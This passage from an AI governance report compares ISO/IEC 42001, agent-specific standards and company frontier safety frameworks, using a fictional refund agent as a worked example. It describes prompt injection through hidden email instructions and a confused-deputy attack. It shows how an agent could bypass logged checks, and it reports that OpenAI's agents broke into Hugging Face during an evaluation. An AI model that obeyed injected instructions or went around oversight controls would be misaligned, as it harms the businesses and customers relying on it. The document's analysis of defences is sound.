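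The disadvantage is that a customer can't verify much. A company that says it "aligns with" the framework has usually assessed itself. Dhiman suggests using ISO/IEC 42001 as the management structure and the NIST functions as the method for handling risk. This seems sensible, especially because it would give auditors better records to examine.

Dhiman reported in mid-2026 that NIST was revising version 1.0 of the framework, but the January 2023 text was still current. Some of the pressure for change is political. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. An agency's framework can change with the government, but changing an ISO standard takes the agreement of many national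 bodies, which makes it slower to improve but harder for one government to rewrite.

### What happened with older certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its long-term effects, but researchers have studied older management-system certificates for decades. The main question is whether companies change how they work or only produce the paperwork.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far more likely to survive, and among the survivors, they had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching accounts for differences the researchers could observe, such as size and industry, but well-managed firms may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive.

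*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed US manufacturing facilities over 11 years. Certified facilities grew faster after certification, but improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers. So at least part of the benefit came from the certificate's value as a signal to buyers, which can bring in orders even when operations have not improved.

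The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more encouraging. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,700 US facilities with a statistical model that tried to account for facilities choosing whether to join. They found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental regulations. Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 would most want to see a similar result, because regulatory compliance is an outcome separate from the certification paperwork.

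But an average can hide big differences between companies. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations and found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour meant to show that they conformed. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it badly. Both groups held the same certificate, so a buyer could not have used it to tell them apart.

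ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001, and many of the same firms audit both. Research on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 is limited and has focused more on company finances than on whether certified firms have fewer breaches. The effect on breaches is hard to study because companies don't always detect or disclose them.

Researchers could study ISO 14001 because US facilities report their toxic releases and regulators record violations. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the job applicants that AI systems wrongly reject or the refunds they mistakenly issue. Without one, researchers will struggle to establish whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm. The older studies suggest that the answer will vary a lot between companies.

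### The best case for the certificate

Defenders of the standard can accept all of this and still argue that certification is worth having because it makes organisations auditable. Many companies have no list of the AI systems they use, nobody responsible for them, and no written limit on how often they may fail, so an outsider has nothing to compare their conduct with. To get a certificate, a company has to put all three in place, and a customer, insurer, regulator or court can then use them. If Northmoor's tool rejects 9% of qualified applicants, the company's own document setting a 5% limit becomes evidence against it.

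*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to consider which standards a policyholder has been audited against and to use the audit reports to speed up their own assessment. It also recommends testing the system's performance and trying to make it misbehave, with the audit as a starting point. The advice is reasonable, though Trout's employer has an interest in a market for audits because it insures AI risks and has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1.

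The second part of the defence is about coverage. The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on listed uses, and a refund agent for online shops isn't one of them. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such list, so Northmoor could put the agent in its management system now, without waiting for new legislation. This is an advantage over a statute, particularly while new types of agent appear faster than laws can change.

But Northmoor could also leave the agent out of the certificate's scope, and it has the most reason to do so if the agent is badly run. A voluntary standard can't prevent this, but a buyer can. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires some of its suppliers with high-risk AI uses to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An online shop has far less bargaining power than Microsoft, but it can still ask Northmoor for a certificate whose scope names the refund agent, and refuse to give the agent access to its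 payment account until Northmoor provides one.

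## Standards written for AI agents

If Northmoor, the fictional company with the refund agent, gets a certificate whose scope names the agent, the shop that buys the agent still doesn't know whether any software would stop a refund above the agreed limit, or whether anyone could reconstruct a disputed refund. Koch and Wellbrock found this gap across the general governance standards. Several newer texts deal specifically with AI agents, and most of them start from a similar complaint.

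Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, objects that the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act never mention AI agents. *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (OVERT), a 2026 specification, is based on a sharper objection, that general frameworks list the controls an organisation should have but rarely explain how to prove that a control ran on a particular occasion. Regulators then receive documents, auditors receive accounts from staff, and incident investigators have to rely on logs that the operator controls.

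The complaint is partly overstated. A text that never mentions agents can still cover them, as ISO/IEC 42001 does when a company puts its agent in scope. One control in the standard's Annex A covers event logs, which a company should keep at least while the AI system is in use. But the company decides whether it needs that control, what goes into the log and who can edit it. University researchers see a problem here, as do companies that sell security products. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), lists two governance failures that matter for Northmoor: audit trails too poor for investigators to use, and harm that nobody can trace to a responsible party.

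### Government work in the United States and Singapore

The US effort began on 17 February 2026 with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three lines of work in more detail. First, NIST holds technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines to help industry develop standards for agents. Second, it works with developers on open protocols that let agents connect to other systems, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects in this area. Third, it researches agent security and identity. NIST's stated aims include US dominance in the technology, so foreign standards bodies may not treat the results as neutral.

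NIST has made the most visible progress on identity. Its February concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. A system separate from the agent's own decision-making should determine what the agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

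These principles are meant to work together against attacks such as the "confused deputy", in which an attacker tricks a program into using authority that the attacker lacks. For example, a customer might email the refund agent an instruction to send another customer's refund to a new card. The agent has permission to make refunds, so a login check alone won't stop the attack. The company also has to limit which orders the agent can act on for each customer, and enforce that limit with fixed rules rather than a language model.

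NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten principles, but companies can already implement parts of them. Narrowly limited credentials that work only with a particular recipient already exist, according to another NIST post on agent identity. NIST plans to follow up the principles with a practice guide that includes example systems.

Its other work on agents is at an earlier stage or has a narrower purpose:

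- NIST has announced sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.
- In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agent systems and invited comments until 18 December.
- NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. They cover training and evaluation by AI developers, so they offer little to a shop with a refund agent.
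- According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also intends to examine how its guidance on logs should change for AI. That is the part Northmoor's customers need most.

A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so NIST calls AI agents "SI agents".

Singapore's government offers testing software as well as guidance, and released its AI Verify toolkit as open source in 2023. AI Verify combines technical tests of a model's fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist of the company's processes. A later tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications that use language models with benchmark questions and simulated attacks. Companies can run both tools themselves as a first-party assessment, and AI Verify has no official pass mark. AI Verify's original tests suit a model that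 screens loans, but they wouldn't show whether an agent respects a payment limit.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and has four parts, under which organisations should assess and limit the risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Northmoor might therefore give its agent access to refunds but not to payroll, and require a person to approve refunds above a certain amount. However, Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the problems of systems with a person in the loop, and a clerk who approves 200 refunds a day will probably stop reading them.

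### Certificates for agents

A shop that wants an outsider's opinion can ask Northmoor to pass AIUC-1 or STAR for AI, but the two use very different checks.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer. Resilient Cyber counts more than 50 safeguards in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The requirements depend on what the agent can do, so an agent that only writes text faces fewer of them than one that runs code.

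In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response uses an unauthorised refund as its example. Under AIUC-1, the evidence would include a list of the tools the agent may use, limits on the rate or size of transactions, and a record of each tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit includes no such tests.

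The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, has long kept a public registry of cloud providers' security practices. It launched an AI version, STAR for AI, in October 2025. STAR for AI has two levels and relies on 243 control objectives for AI in general, not just agents.

| | Subject of the check | Checker | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Controls on a named agent system, plus attempts to make it misbehave | Outside auditors review the controls; AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate | Tests every quarter; new certificate every year |
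| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company's answers to a questionnaire | The company itself | Every year |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 management system | An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier; the Alliance's software scores the answers | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance |

STAR's main advantage is its public registry, where a buyer can read a company's answers before signing a contract. But Level 1 is only as reliable as the company that fills in the form, and Level 2 has the same limits as ISO/IEC 42001, including the company's freedom to choose the scope. Neither level focuses on testing the agent by attacking it.

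Quarterly tests suit agents better than yearly audits, but Northmoor could connect its agent to a new system the day after a test and run it for three months before the next one. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval limits should trigger a new assessment. It prefers to reassess only the affected controls if the company can show that the change didn't affect the others. This is a sensible compromise, but the company usually decides what a change affected, and a new tool can have effects its developers did not expect.

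### From a refund request to a signed record

The Agent Control Standard (ACS), described in TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (2026), defines hooks, which are points in an agent's software where a separate program can step in before an action takes effect, for example when the agent calls a tool, runs code or hands work to another agent. The program can allow, deny or modify the action. ACS also covers a common log format and an inventory of the agent's components. OVERT focuses on proving afterwards that a check like this took place.

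Suppose a customer writes that a €60 kettle arrived broken, and the shop lets Northmoor's agent refund up to €100 per order without asking anyone. With controls of this kind, the refund could go as follows:

1. The agent sends the refund tool a request for €60 on a particular order.
2. A hook holds the request and passes it to a policy program, which follows fixed rules. The program checks the agent's identity, the amount and whether the order has already had a refund.
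3. The program returns "allow". For a request of €140, it could refuse, or cut the amount to €100 if the shop wanted that.
4. Software outside the agent's control writes a record of the time, the agent, the request, the version of the policy and the verdict. It then signs the record with a secret key that the agent can't reach.
5. The payment system makes the refund. The record goes into storage, and an independent organisation receives a fingerprint of it.

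The signature is a number that the software computes from the record and the secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single digit of the file changes the code. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, someone who secretly alters record 500 has to recompute every later record.

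Northmoor could rewrite the records if it held the key and all the copies. It couldn't hide the change from an outsider who already had the latest hash, because the rewritten records would no longer match it. This is the practical reason OVERT bars an organisation from vouching for itself and requires independent "attestation providers" to verify the evidence.

OVERT also keeps customers' emails and order details with the operator, so only hashes and signed receipts leave. Hashing alone is weak protection for a simple value such as an amount of money, because an outsider could hash all 10,000 amounts from €0.01 to €100 and see which one matches. The software therefore has to mix random data into each record before hashing it.

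### What the signed record proves

The record in the example is good evidence that this check ran on this request, under this version of the policy, and returned "allow". The independent organisation's copy shows that the record existed by the time the fingerprint arrived. If the shop later accuses Northmoor of using a €500 limit that day, Northmoor can produce the policy whose hash appears in the record.

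The signature proves only that somebody with the key signed the record. A faulty program could sign "allow" without running any check, so an assessor has to examine the program that produces the records as well as the records.

The record doesn't prove that the policy was right. The program in the example never looked at the kettle, so a customer who lied would still get a refund, and the record would show nothing wrong. A customer could also get one by hiding instructions to the agent in an email. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 such attacks in which an agent using GPT-4, now an old model, obeyed roughly one in four. If the hidden text requests €90, the check allows it because the amount is within the limit. An agent could also refund €60 on each of three orders from the same customer and pass each time, unless the policy adds them up. AIUC therefore recommends monitoring the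 sequence of an agent's actions and their consequences as well as its final output.

The record also doesn't prove that every refund passed through the check. Northmoor's agent might still have a password for the payment provider's website from an earlier version. Refunds made that way would leave no signed record, so even thousands of valid records can't rule them out.

The payment provider's own refund log, which the agent doesn't write, can reveal gaps in the signed records. If that log lists 1,000 refunds by the agent in a month and Northmoor can match signed records to only 988, the other 12 either bypassed the check or their records were lost. The comparison works only if the agent has its own identity with the payment provider, so that its refunds don't get mixed up with the clerk's. The comparison is much harder for emails, because the receiving system belongs to a stranger who has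 no reason to share its log.

The record also does not explain why the agent asked for the refund. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board against relying on the model's written reasoning for this, because it may not match the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, with the model's own account as an unverified supplement. Those records are enough to decide who owes whom €60, but an engineer trying to prevent the mistake from happening again will often want the reasoning too.

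### Who writes these texts and who uses them

Many of the people who say that existing standards are inadequate for agents also sell a remedy. AIUC does so openly. Two of ACS's coordinators, including Michael Bargury, work for Zenity, the agent security company he co-founded. The author of Resilient Cyber's favourable account of AIUC-1 belongs to the consortium behind that standard. These interests give them a reason to exaggerate their complaint, though it may still be right.

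In reply, Bargury argues that companies can't govern agents with instructions that merely ask them to behave, which is true whoever benefits from it. ACS is open source under a permissive licence, and its coordinators want contributors from other companies. OVERT comes with a promise not to charge patent royalties to anyone whose product conforms. These are good answers for a technical specification, because competitors can read the text, build their own versions and publish any faults they find.

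They are less helpful for a certificate, which depends on the tester's judgement. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and has an insurance business. Outside auditors review the controls, but their accreditation is specific to AIUC-1. As a precedent for combining insurance and safety standards, Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. An insurer that passes a dangerous product may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a real incentive to test properly. The incentive is weaker where the people harmed never make a claim, such as a customer who doesn't notice a missing refund. Trout and colleagues also want accreditation programmes for outside auditors, which could reduce AIUC's control over its own scheme if a separate body ran them.

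AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers could spread the same false confidence widely. Both statements run against its commercial interest, which makes them somewhat more credible.

Publication on a standards body's website can also mislead buyers. In *AI Governance Verified*, Hillier (2026), of the company Certisyn, proposes a signed monthly statement that would compare a company's claims about its AI governance with its logs and other evidence. The proposal appears on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can submit a draft. It is an individual submission that no part of the IETF has adopted, and it expires in February 2027. A draft becomes an IETF standard only after review, consensus and formal approval.

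Hillier promises that the same evidence will always produce the same result, but he leaves the scoring method out of the document, so an outsider couldn't recompute a result from it. His claim that ISO/IEC 42001 yields nothing verifiable goes too far, since a buyer can check an accredited certificate, though not what the agent did on a given day. To his credit, he has the draft defer to the established frameworks wherever it conflicts with them.

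There is little independent evidence of who uses any of these texts. Resilient Cyber names Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the members of the AIUC-1 consortium, but members have not necessarily certified an agent. Anyone can count the entries in the STAR registry, but a Level 1 entry shows only that a company completed a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents, which suggests that few keep signed records. For now, a shop will learn more by comparing a month of Northmoor's refund records with its own payment log than by asking which of these texts Northmoor follows.

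## Company safety frameworks and their capability thresholds

Northmoor rents the language model behind its refund agent from a developer. A shop that checks its refund records learns nothing about the model's other abilities, such as whether it can help a stranger make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Neither Northmoor nor the shop has the access or expertise to test for abilities like these. The developer does, and it makes promises about them in its company safety framework.

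Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

### From a severe harm to a published decision

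The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. Those for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are a good example:

1. The developer names a severe harm, in this case a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. It defines a capability threshold. Anthropic's is an AI system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
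3. It tests its models for that ability. Anthropic uses quick tests of biological knowledge and has also supported a trial in a real laboratory.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
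5. Somebody decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic this is the chief executive together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.
6. The developer publishes its reasoning. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages removed.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to an if-then promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a precise version that pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that the safeguards work. For instance, a developer could promise that if a model helps novices complete half the steps of a dangerous procedure, the model's filters must stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts to get that help, and that the developer will pause if they don't. The published frameworks are much vaguer.

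Part of the reason is that step 3 is hard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about the policy's rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing a knowledge test doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is high either. The laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, in May 2025, as a precaution. That was the right response to an unclear result, although it gave the company a weak case for asking its competitors to do the same.

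### Three frameworks compared

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is at the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to such a harm and at the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

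The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The company's tests are meant to give it early warning, so it can prepare a response before a model reaches one of these levels.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
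|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, self-improvement (two levels each) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
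| Outside review | Compulsory in one case; otherwise optional or at the request of the company's trust | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | When Google thinks it appropriate |
| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, advised by the same group | Google |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that reached OpenAI's highest cyber level might not cross any threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic could still restrict such a model, but its framework wouldn't require it to.

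The trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. An outside review is required only if Anthropic judges that the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and that the public version leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

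All the company frameworks have loose amendment rules. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the changes, which makes revisions easy to trace but gives outsiders no time to object.

All three companies also make some allowance for what their competitors do. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google notes that one developer's security measures lose much of their social value if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. These allowances are reasonable for any single company, since someone who can't use one model to build a weapon will use another. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against each other's,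 their standards could decline together.

### How independent graders score them

Stelling and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. In December 2025 they graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

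Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the language-model developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The study's "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion, is only 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
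| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could copy what other industries do. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't thought of in advance. On the most important decisions, such as pausing development, many used phrases like "may consider", which do not commit them to act.

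Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. A precise tolerance would combine a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing more than 1,000 deaths. Bengio and colleagues also note the lack of quantitative risk limits and standard outside audits. Without a stated number, outsiders can't see whether the risk a company accepts is going up. A company could fairly answer that nobody has the data to calculate such a probability for a new AI model, and that an invented figure would be worse than none, but it still accepts some level of risk when it releases the model.

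The scores have limits. The benchmark comes from earlier work by SaferAI's own researchers, and it sets a standard that industries with decades of accidents behind them took a long time to reach. The study also checks whether a commitment appears in the document, so a company could raise its score with a promise it later breaks. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its 34% score no longer describes the current policy.

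The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, no company did better than a C+.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the former.

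Anthropic gave three reasons. The test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, governments had turned from safety towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The underlying argument is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

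GovAI's analysts give this a qualified defence. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow in practice, but they add that the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. Anthropic also deserves some credit for not keeping the pledge on paper by defining the safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, which it said would undermine the spirit of the policy.

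One critic, the blogger thezvi, replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection is strong because competition was foreseeable in 2023. A pledge to stop without adequate safeguards matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it faced that choice.

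Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying development, but only in two narrow circumstances. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Neither will be easy to establish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

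### A threshold that is hard to recognise

Anthropic first included a threshold for AI research in its policy in October 2024 and has revised the definition repeatedly since. Under version 3.4, the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

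Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared Anthropic's figures with this definition in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold year instead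 of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate notice on the company's news or policy pages. (Zinner shares the byline with a bot, but the article quotes the filing directly.) Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

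Acting on expectations makes sense, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But the filing doesn't identify the future models, the acceleration expected from them or the date, so anyone who wanted to dispute the decision would have no specific forecast to challenge.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and search them for threats from staff and AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports that outsiders review, but it does not promise to stop. Even so, Amodei announced a delay in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced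 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different steps, since a developer can train a model and use it internally without releasing it.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. The delay supports the company's claim that it would still pause when it saw good reason to. But it doesn't replace the old pledge, because outsiders couldn't have predicted it from the policy and Anthropic can end it at any time.

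### OpenAI releases a model at its highest level

OpenAI kept its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and, on 1 September 2026, announced in its post *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it. Two days later, it began giving selected customers access to Astra, with wider access to follow.

In the April 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls required at that level. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until 28 August. But under the framework, OpenAI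 could set the standard for the new controls, judge that it had met it, and resume work without any outsider's agreement, and the whole process took about four weeks.

The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI argues generally that vetted security teams should get more access because defenders need to find vulnerabilities in their systems before attackers do.

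One problem is that the refusals have to withstand everyone who tries to get around them. Another is that rules about customers don't address risks inside the company. In July, before any customer had Astra, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The April 2025 framework already required safeguards against this type of risk during development, but outsiders have little way to check them.

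The Critical label probably affected what OpenAI released and to whom, but it did not bring the halt that a reader of the 2025 text might have expected. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the next model may face a different test.

### A mixed record on smaller promises

Most commitments in a framework are less drastic than a pause. Anthropic kept its promise to introduce stronger protections against biological misuse. It also promised to build an automated system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished the system on 6 October, almost three months early.

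On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It completed one set of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and did not design the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy required. It considered the risk from all of these minimal, which is plausible. But it responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval from three months to six, and to the missing margin by changing the policy to note that current methods couldn't predict that margin. These may well be better rules, but they also show how a company that grades itself can correct a breach by changing the requirement.

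### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, and their access has improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an internal report that Anthropic gave the reviewers. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions.

METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

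METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. His argument is serious, but the secrecy also benefits Anthropic, so readers can't tell how much of it safety requires.

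METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it the model access and free usage it needs for its work. It is therefore much closer to being a third-party assessor than a consultant whom the developer pays and directs is.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this arrangement. Amodei has since proposed a law that would give such evaluators the same kind of access as employees. For now, they work by agreement with the company, and the terms of that agreement determine what they can publish.

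### What frameworks cover and leave out

Company safety frameworks cover two things that standards and statutes often miss: specific catastrophic capabilities, and what developers do internally before they have a product. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its own risks, but a developer could meet every clause without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it is never released. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems mostly concern products on the market or in use.

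This coverage depends on the company's commitment to it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic also has a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which it uses to comply with laws that require one, and that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. In an exchange about a longer list of complaints, Amodei pointed to costly choices his company had made, including strict biological filters and the delay of an earlier model, Mythos. These claims are compatible, because a company can make costly choices for safety without binding itself to make them again.

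Company safety frameworks leave out most of the everyday harm that AI does. If Northmoor's ranking tool wrongly rejects 9% of qualified applicants, or its agent refunds the wrong customer, no model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic deliberately limits its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to catastrophic risks and handles other harms through separate documents such as its usage policy. This is sensible, since a document that covered every harm would probably end up with the same checklist for a bioweapon and a biased chatbot.

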